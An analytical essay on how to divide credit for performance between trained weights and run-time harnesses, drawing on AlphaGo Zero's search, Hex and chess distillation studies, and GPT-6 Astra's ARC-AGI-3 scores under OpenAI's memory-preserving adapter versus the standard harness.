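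Matching seems to me a good answer for a test like ARC, provided the list of innate knowledge is about right. If both sides start with the same notions of objects and number, neither gains an advantage from them. The argument from evolution's slow transfer of information is weaker. Chollet's own formula measures priors as a fraction of the solution, and he told Patel that the program for any ARC task is extremely simple, so a small amount of inherited geometry could make up a large part of it. Some human advantages also appear to be quite specific. People do much better on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing an if-then rule, when it concerns social exchange than when it is abstract. Some psychologists attribute this to a mechanism that evolved for reasoning about social exchange.

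I think the objection still has force when applied to the exemption for ways of learning. Patel argued that training on more data also improves a model's ability to learn. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after receiving a dictionary and grammar book in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model was reusing a template from its training data. If Patel was right, some of what training puts into the weights is a way of learning, and it should get the exemption that Chollet gives to the products of evolution. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Chollet concedes that the line between learning strategies and knowledge is subjective, since the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could be classified as either. How much of the weights' 20 bits remains after the discount depends on where that line falls, and Chollet offers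 no way to measure where it falls in a trained network.

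## Go and chess programs with and without search

Weights and harness are easiest to separate in board games. The harness is mostly a tree search, and anyone can switch it off by having the program play whichever move its trained network rates highest. The strength of both versions can then be measured on one scale through games between programs. The best-documented case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. Google DeepMind (2017) announced that it had won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had defeated a world champion.

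### How AlphaGo Zero plays and learns

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program built around a single network. The network takes a position $s$, including its recent history, and produces two outputs, $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $p$ gives each move a probability. The number $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program runs many simulations, which gradually build a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation has three steps:

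1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest $Q + U$, and repeat at each later position until the path reaches the edge of the tree. $Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has seldom tried.
2. Run the network once on the position reached, to get probabilities for the moves from there and an estimate of who is winning.
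3. Carry that estimate back along the path, updating the averages and adding one to each move's visit count.

The bonus is

$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. For the strongest play, the program then makes the move with the most visits.

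Suppose that only two moves are legal, the network gives the first 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent, and $c$ is 1. The simulations keep finding an average value of 0.1 after the first move and 0.2 after the second. The first move gets most of the early visits because of its large bonus, but the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. After 1,600 simulations, the second move has about 1,250 visits and the first about 350, so the program plays the second move, whereas the network alone would have chosen the first.

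The visit counts also become training data. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, searching before every move. For each position it stores each move's share of the visits, $\pi$ (22 and 78 per cent in the example), and the final result, $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

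The first term moves the value estimate towards the game's result, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. In the example, training would raise the second move's probability from 10 per cent towards 78. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better targets for the next round of training.

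Google DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher, in the sense that the network without search learned from the network with search. The final training run lasted 40 days and 29 million games, so the finished weights contain the amortised results of an enormous amount of direct optimisation.

### One set of weights, two places in the ranking

Silver and colleagues entered the finished program in a tournament against its predecessors, with five seconds per move. They also entered the raw network, which played the move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead.

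| Player | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion in 2015, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero ranks above all three when its network is combined with search, but below AlphaGo Fan when the network plays alone. Neither ranking shows whether AlphaGo Zero's network was better than AlphaGo Fan's networks, because AlphaGo Fan used search in both comparisons, running on 176 graphics processors.

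The removal rule credits AlphaGo Zero's search with 2,130 points. The tournament had no player that ran the search with an untrained network, so its results can't be used to calculate the weights' credit under the same rule or a Shapley value for either part.

Silver and colleagues also compared four network designs, trained on the same self-play games and run with the same search, which amounts to applying the replacement rule. Switching from the older layers to residual layers, which add each block's input to its output, gained over 600 Elo. Combining the separate move and value networks into one gained about 600 more.

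### What an Elo gap measures

The difference between two Elo ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Silver and colleagues write the Elo formula with base $e$, but their statement that a 200-point gap means a 75 per cent chance of winning requires base 10. With base 10, the 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master gives AlphaGo Zero an 87 per cent chance of winning. It won 89 games out of 100 in a separate match with much longer thinking times, so the formula works well for a gap of that size.

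A gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 211,000 to one. Nobody played enough games to observe such odds, so the figure relies on the formula holding across all the players in between. The formula assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C even more often. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that Elo ratings are useless for rock-paper-scissors, where strength is not transitive. Silver and colleagues had to include AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because self-play otherwise made the ratings unrealistically high.

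Yudkowsky's measure needs an outcome and a baseline, so the base-2 logarithm of 211,000, which is 17.7, can't be read as a number of bits on its own. If the outcome is a won game and the baseline is the raw network playing in AlphaGo Zero's place, the number of bits depends on the opponent. Against another copy of the raw network, the baseline wins half the time, so a win is worth 1 bit. A win is worth about 15 bits against AlphaGo Master and 17.7 against the full AlphaGo Zero. The Elo gap between AlphaGo Zero and its raw network is 2,130 points whichever opponent they face. Elo therefore compares two players, while optimisation power depends on what one of them achieved and how hard it was in the circumstances.

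### Trading training for search

More search can make up for weaker weights, and more training can replace some of the search. Jones measured how much of one replaces the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a method closely related to AlphaGo Zero's, to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then rated 2,800 snapshots saved during training with about 700 million games.

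Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions in the tree. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the run-time computation. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position, which leaves only the network. At this rate, a program with 100 times the training computation of another could match its rating with 1/225 of the computation during play. Their owners' costs would still be very different, since training happens once and search happens at every move.

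Jones was surprised that one kind of computation could so easily replace the other, but suggested that this was because search during play has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise. Training also used search, however. The self-play games ran a tree search of 64 positions for each move, so much of the additional training computation was search done earlier.

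The exchange rate between training and search comes from one simple game on a small board, with searches of at most 512 positions. Ratings also had a ceiling, since the best programs already played about as well as MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in strength with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but those results don't measure how much search a given amount of training can replace.

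Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number won. In that toy model, doubling a large number of draws adds about one bit of optimisation and 120 Elo points, so Elo rises with bits. Jones says the resemblance to his results may be a coincidence, and the measured slope of 500 Elo for a tenfold increase in training computation is steeper than the toy model's 400.

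A much larger range of search budgets appears in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which rates a chess network alongside a much smaller one trained to copy it:

| Searches per move | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | Not given |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The smaller network with 100,000 searches is over 1,200 points stronger than the larger one with none, but weaker than the larger one with a tenth as much search. Returns to search diminish sharply. The last tenfold increase added only 137 of the 1,593 points the larger network gained from search. A single exchange rate would therefore be a poor guide across this range.

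### A chess player trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to put the benefits of search entirely into the weights. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, they had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters, plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) has since used Stockfish 17 in the same role.

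In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign losing positions that the transformer might fail to convert into wins, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish its tactical mistakes more severely. They describe the human rating as grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling any searchless network grandmaster level, because online ratings are well above in-person ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the label to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and reports five wins out of five against one player rated above 2,100, which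 is decent evidence that the network is strong but not that it plays at grandmaster level.

Ruoss and colleagues' transformer receives the current position but almost none of the game's history, which causes two weaknesses. It can't detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw, so additional software checks for this. It may also fail to make progress in an overwhelmingly winning position, because several moves look equally good and it has no memory of the plan it was following. When its five best moves all score above 99 per cent, the software checks this assessment with Stockfish and, if it is confirmed, plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The system on Lichess therefore used a search engine in some games, though only to finish off positions that were nearly won. It is unclear how much this added to the rating.

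Ruoss and colleagues also rated AlphaZero and Leela with and without search, in a tournament where their own transformer scored 2,299:

| Program | Most probable move | Best predicted value | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

AlphaZero ranks below the transformer when its search is off and above it when its search is on. Search adds 693 points over a baseline that plays the most probable move, and 478 over one that plays the move with the best predicted value. Both baselines count as searchless, but the second looks one move ahead, because it evaluates the position after each legal move.

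Later networks play better without search and use much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) rates a 191-million-parameter Leela network at 2,374 when it plays its most probable move, with about one fifty-sixth of the computation that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer uses. Without search, it beats an older Leela network of similar size by 278 points when both play their most probable move, and by 298 when both choose moves by predicted value. The paper describes the new network's advantage as over 100 points when each network runs in the full engine with search. The figures come from different tournaments, but they suggest that search makes up for part of the older network's weakness. An improvement in weights can therefore look considerably larger without the harness than with it.

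### Whether the strength belongs to Stockfish

The transformer's weights choose nearly all its moves, and removing Stockfish after training would have little effect on most games. The transformer solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions appeared in its training data, so the weights had not simply memorised the answers. But without Stockfish's evaluations, the transformer would have had nothing to predict in training. Under the removal rule, the weights and the evaluations each get credit for nearly the whole result.

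Evidence from other networks suggests that the teacher matters a great deal. Leela's network also learns to imitate search, because training fits its move probabilities to the search's visit counts (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). Monroe and colleagues trained networks on self-play games from two different kinds of model and found that the resulting players were almost equally strong. They concluded that the strength of the teacher, search included, is far more important than the type of model inside it. The student's design still has some effect, since a better representation of the board's geometry added 83 Elo with the same training data and about the same number of parameters.

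Miłosz and colleagues tested how much a network that had learned to imitate search could improve by training without it. They trained a Leela network rated 2,374 for about 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 Elo, with a margin of error of 8, and the researchers warn that choosing the best of many versions probably exaggerates the gain. Longer training might do more, but nearly all of the network's strength still came from learning to imitate search. They also trained a version on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent while its rating fell by 258 points, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for games when dividing credit.

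According to Ruoss and colleagues, the network that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions learned from an earlier version of Stockfish, which relied on human chess heuristics. Some of the credit for Stockfish's strength therefore belongs to the people who wrote those heuristics.

Crediting the weights makes sense for someone who wants to run a strong player on another computer, because copying them transfers most of the ability. Someone who wants to repeat the method in another field should credit the whole training process, including Stockfish, because the method needs a teacher that is already strong. Ruoss and colleagues think a student is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. Their student finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data.

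Switching off the external search may also leave some search inside the weights. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents a model that predicts a series of future moves when choosing the next one. It outperformed a transformer that predicted only the next move by 653 Elo, and a transformer with a 100-simulation tree search by 542. The model has no separate search program to remove, so its lookahead would count as part of the weights' contribution. Researchers have also found signs of learned lookahead in Leela's ordinary networks, though Miłosz and colleagues report evidence that the final layer often replaces a winning move with a safer one.

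### Language models without a standard baseline

Language models can play chess too, but their ratings are harder to interpret. Ruoss and colleagues measured a rating of 1,755 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct against other programs on Lichess. They gave it the full record of each game in standard notation to reduce errors and left out GPT-4 because it had struggled to finish games without illegal moves in earlier tests. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) calls OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 exhibition between AI models, the best reasoning model at chess. Its researchers knew of no language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words, but their survey dates from April 2026 and may be out of date.

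Even AlphaGo Zero's raw network needs some software to supply the legal moves and play the most probable one. This minimal harness is uncontroversial because the rules of Go determine most of it. With a language model, the evaluator has to decide whether an illegal move loses the game or earns another attempt, or whether to prevent illegal moves by listing the legal ones in the prompt. Each choice could produce a different rating from the same weights.

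A language model's weights give only probabilities for the next piece of text, so some software must choose a piece, add it to the text, run the model again and decide when to stop. An evaluator could forbid intermediate reasoning to get as close as possible to testing the network alone. But developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, so this would test those models under conditions they weren't trained for. Allowing reasoning brings some run-time search back into the test. Both tests are reasonable, and they may rank two models differently.

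The size of the search's contribution also doesn't transfer to language-model harnesses. AlphaGo Zero's search can compute the exact position that follows every move, and the rules determine who has won. A harness for a language model can sometimes run a program's tests, but it usually cannot predict what a website, a customer or a laboratory experiment will do. The system has to act to find out, and it may not be able to undo the action.

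## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newest language model, GPT-6 Astra, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 98.6 per cent in another, both at maximum reasoning effort. The games and weights were the same, and neither harness contained a search program or advice on how to play. The harnesses differed mainly in what the model could keep from one move to the next.

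### The games and the score

ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of ARC, François Chollet's collection of puzzles, and the first in which the solver has to act. Each game is shown on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal without instructions. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

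The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The official scores come from the semi-private set.

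The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Let $h_l$ be the number that a good but not exceptional human tester used on level $l$, and $a_l$ the number that the AI system used. A completed level earns

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and an unfinished level earns nothing. (The paper says that a level can earn at most 115 per cent, but its formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132.) For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

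$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

so later levels count for more, and fast play on early levels can't make up for missing the later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Suppose a game has six levels. A system matches the human action count on the first three, takes twice as many actions as humans on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It earns $1+2+3+4\times 0.25 = 7$ out of 21, or 33 per cent. A system that finished every level of every game with twice the human number of actions would score only 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run on any level at five times the human median, when finishing would earn only about 4 per cent of the level's credit.

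Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. A system can think for an hour or simulate a thousand moves between two key presses without lowering its score, though the computation still costs money. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, but not how much computation it uses to learn from that experience.

A random player is a much weaker baseline than the human testers. To accept a level, ARC Prize required that random play win it no more than once in 10,000 tries, although the easy first levels can fall short of this. Completing a later level is therefore worth at least 13.3 bits against random play. But the published score averages partial credits, so it can't be converted into bits.

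### What each harness carries forward

Since the weights stay fixed during play, anything the model learns about a game must be in the data that the harness sends with the next request. Astra, like other recent models, reasons privately before it writes a visible reply. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model includes in its visible replies but discards the private reasoning after each move. ARC Prize uses this minimal interface for every developer's models.

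The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses *compaction*, which summarises earlier parts of a conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, adapter |
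|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra performed better and cost less with the adapter at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort that it solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs took 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and finished about 3.66 times faster. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize claims human parity only for the adapter run, not for the Standard one.

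At maximum effort, the 55 games cost about $475 each in the Standard harness and $315 each with the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize's testing policy rules out averaging, so each score comes from a single run, and differences of a point or two between the adapter scores probably mean little. The policy also limits a run to $10,000, but every run in the table cost more than that.

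Astra kept careful visible notes in the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that the model had invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. One note gave the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player was facing and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. Despite these notes, the model lost more than a third of the available score.

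### Effort and memory as substitutes

How much reasoning effort matters depends on the harness. Comparing low effort with maximum effort gives:

| Harness | Low effort | Maximum effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 points |
| Provider Adapter | 98.0% | 98.6% | 0.6 points |
| Gain from adapter | 80.5 points | 35.9 points | |

The interaction is $98.6 - 62.7 - 98.0 + 17.5 = -44.6$ points. It is negative, unlike the one in the sampling example, because effort and memory partly substitute for each other. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can partly reconstruct it by thinking harder before the next move, but the extra thinking adds little if the reasoning is still there.

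The size of this interaction is partly due to the scoring scale. With the adapter, low effort already gives 98 per cent, so more effort could add at most two points. The results show that Astra needs little reasoning effort on these games if it can remember them. Effort might matter again on harder games, where adapter scores would be well below 100 per cent. The best adapter score came at high effort, not maximum, as one might expect if the remaining differences are only noise.

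Effort could thus account for 45 points of Astra's result or less than one, depending on whether it is added before or after the adapter. The Shapley value averages over both orders, giving 22.9 points to effort and 58.2 to the adapter. A developer choosing an effort setting, though, needs only the row for their own harness.

### OpenAI's experiment in July

OpenAI had identified the problem before Astra's release. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent on the official test, although it could finish long commercial games in other harnesses. OpenAI's researchers examined Sol's attempts and found that it thought for a long time about each action but made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traces much of the failure to memory. ARC Prize had already examined logs of weaker models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5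 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, using coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game.

They found two causes. First, the harness discarded the private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in long games Sol also lost the record of its earlier moves.

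OpenAI then ran the 25 public games again, retaining the private reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI also changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, but says this made little difference because its system splits the grids into about one token per character.

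OpenAI gives one figure for both changes together, so the 25-point gain can't be divided between them. ARC Prize's later results for Astra suggest that retained reasoning may not account for the larger share. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet switching to the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the conversation, presumably accounts for most of that increase. Two more runs, one with each feature alone, would help separate their effects.

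In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This is the oddest result in the table, and a memory problem could explain it too. With no private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may move some of that thinking into private reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and a single run at each setting isn't enough to test this one.

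The official harness seems to have stayed much the same between July and September. In March, the system prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. OpenAI's July description of past moves and brief notes is consistent with this, as is ARC Prize's September description of notes that the model chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the guide to the test software, mentions no change, though a user guide wouldn't necessarily do so. ARC Prize's clear changes in September were adding a second harness and naming the first. In March, it had described its official tests as using no harness, even though software already determined what the model could remember.

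### How the ranking moves

The best semi-private scores in the Standard harness differ considerably from those in the comparison table that OpenAI published at Astra's launch, in *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's launch table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Changing Astra's harness changes the gaps between the models' scores but not their ranking. In the launch table, Astra leads Sol by 92.1 points, of which 37.2 come from putting Astra in a different harness. A footnote says that OpenAI ran Astra with its own software, which changes two settings, and that the changes don't specifically target the benchmark. The table reports the best score at any effort level, which is why it lists Astra at 99.9 rather than 98.6.

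Many readers evidently missed the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. TNW corrected the comparison to 62.7 against 7.8, which is still an eightfold increase. Those two scores are the right starting point for estimating how much OpenAI's models improved between Sol and Astra.

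The ranking of models can change too. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the official record with 30.16 per cent, far ahead of Sol. OpenAI then reported 38.3 per cent for Sol with its own settings, which put Sol in front, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But OpenAI's figure came from the public games and the official one from the semi-private games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games materially easier, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy says they are harder. Sol's scores on the official harness, 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, support the paper. With OpenAI's settings, Sol might therefore have scored below 38.3 per cent on the semi-private games, and perhaps below Opus 5.

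Reasoning effort can also change which model scores higher within one harness. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5 per cent in the Standard harness, below Opus 5's 30.16 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Opus 5 was tested only at "High" effort because the testing window was short, so a longer test might have given it a better score. Different developers' effort labels may also refer to different amounts of computation.

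Even the Standard scores may not be fully comparable. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead in July came from the connection. ARC Prize has promised to label the harness for every future result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now allows for both kinds. However, ARC Prize's September announcement gives adapter scores only for Astra, so it doesn't show how Opus 5 would perform with the memory features that Anthropic designed for it.

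### The shared interface and the developer's own

ARC Prize wants the Standard harness to show how models compare through the same minimal interface. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A shared interface also limits how much a developer can improve its score by tuning the software around the model.

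OpenAI argues that the Standard harness tests Sol and Astra under conditions they weren't trained for. Its models' private reasoning stays in the conversation during training, as it does in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Customers who use the recommended settings get that memory too. On this view, a low score in the official harness partly reflects the harness and would lead customers to underestimate the product.

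Chollet accepted part of this argument in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He said that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The September decision to publish both scores follows from that position.

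OpenAI has the better argument about predicting what its products will do. The Standard harness is neutral in that every model runs in the same software, but this doesn't remove the harness's influence from the comparison, because it can affect models differently. A model trained to reason in private would lose a lot under it, while one trained to reason mostly in its visible replies would lose little.

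The human comparison also favours the adapter. ARC Prize's stated policy is to try to give people and AI systems the same testing procedure. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment before and did not have to play from written notes alone. But the adapter may preserve far more detail than a person could.

Outsiders can inspect everything the Standard harness carries forward, but with the adapter, part of the system runs on the developer's computers, where ARC Prize cannot inspect it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that this problem is general, because a model may already be using tools behind its API, the connection through which customers reach it. The paper also predicts that the best general ideas in harnesses will move behind the API. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first applied to GPT-3 and which later became part of OpenAI's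 o1. As more of these ideas move there, a test of "the model" through an API will include more of what used to be part of the harness.

### Credit for stored reasoning

Suppose Astra works out on its tenth move that a red block moves only when a blue one is beside it. The weights produced that conclusion from what the model had seen, but it can help on the eleventh move only if the harness sends it back to the model. Under the removal rule, with the Standard harness as the baseline, the adapter gets credit for 35.9 points at maximum effort.

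It makes sense to credit the 35.9 points to both the weights and the harness, since each contribution would be of little use without the other. The weights wrote the reasoning, and the harness kept it available through OpenAI's memory software. That software adds no information about any game and would retain reasoning on any other subject equally well.

Credit is harder to assign with compaction because someone or something has to decide what to leave out. The model decides this in the Standard harness, but with compaction the developer's system produces the summary, perhaps using the same weights or other software. If a different model wrote the summaries, some of the credit for remembering the right things would belong to that model.

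Who gets credit for a score matters in practice when one model uses another's notes. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes agents that learn the public games from manuals written by GPT-5.6. With those manuals, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 per cent in one run and 88.78 in another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 in the run labelled "cold". A reader who saw only Gemini's name and the 96.42 score would conclude that Gemini had explored 25 unfamiliar games very efficiently, when GPT-5.6 had done much of the exploring.

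These figures come from Agno, the vendor that released the software, and cover only public games. In none of the ten runs on its scoreboard did Gemini play without the manuals, so nobody can calculate from them how much the manuals added. The manuals evidently didn't guarantee success, and the weights of both the model that wrote them and the model that read them still mattered. DeepSeek V4 Flash had reached 50.10 per cent when its run was stopped, and Claude Opus 5 was at 59.13 per cent with its run unfinished.

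Astra's case is simpler if it writes its own summaries, because the same weights are then used to write and read the memory. But the knowledge of a particular game is in the memory, not in the weights, so a copy of the weights without that memory would have to learn each game again.

### Harnesses made for particular games

Memory that starts empty is different from a harness that already contains the answers. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human players' moves. It would be useless on any other game, and all the credit for its score belongs to those players. This is why ARC Prize never lists public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

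Most specialised harnesses are less extreme. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses, showed them only three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and then tested the harnesses on all 25. Performance varied widely between games. In a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0.0 per cent with and without the harness.

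The paper takes this as clear evidence that success on games a harness's designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. The Decoder likewise described one game as known and the other as unfamiliar. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper says the researchers were working from. If that account is right, the Duke harness worked very well on one new game and failed completely on another. The example doesn't show that the harness worked only on games its designers had seen, but it does show that a harness's gain in one game is a poor guide to its gain in the next, which is reason enough not to read the 97.1 as a measure of generality.

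The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could perceive the grids and send valid moves well enough to win almost perfectly when given the right strategy from outside. Its score of zero in the minimal harness did not reveal that ability. The ability matters to anyone assessing what other people might do with the weights, even if the strategy came from engineers at Duke.

Even when specialised harnesses are excluded, a developer could specialise the weights by training a model on millions of artificial games that resemble the benchmark. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier versions of ARC. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's correct number codes for colours, although the prompt had neither named the benchmark nor explained the codes. ARC Prize's defence is to keep the scored games private and make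 them unlike the public ones. Both of Astra's scores depend on that defence, because neither harness shows what was in the training data.

### Tools that the model writes for itself

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that lets the model write and run code. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes this harness as a minimal addition to a simple coding agent. The harness keeps a log of the game that the agent's programs can read. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the game it was playing, replayed its recorded actions in it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule it had got wrong. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions, PRO-LONG came within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier harness while using about a fifth as many tokens.

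Astra wrote its own set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding routes. It then added one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one for checking its predictions against what happened. In other games it wrote search algorithms and planners.

This is run-time search, as in AlphaGo Zero, but Astra was not given the rules of tu93 and had to infer them by playing before its programs could simulate moves. The benchmark's scoring does not count simulated moves, so a good simulator can greatly reduce the number of real actions.

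Once a tool exists, ordinary software does the searching, and the weights only have to start it and read the result. The sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs, is part of the harness, but the weights produced the maze solver during the test. ARC Prize sensibly treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and gives no score for them. It also points out that its human testers had no code interpreter. A sandbox could add at most a tenth of a point to Astra's best adapter score on the semi-private games.

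Whether an engineer or the model wrote a tool matters most for judging generality. An engineer who writes a maze solver for tu93 has rebuilt the system for one game. If the system writes the solver itself after encountering the maze, no one has rebuilt it, so its ability to make such tools counts towards its generality. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects results from other people's harnesses, similarly requires submissions to be general purpose, although most of its scores are self-reported and come from public games.

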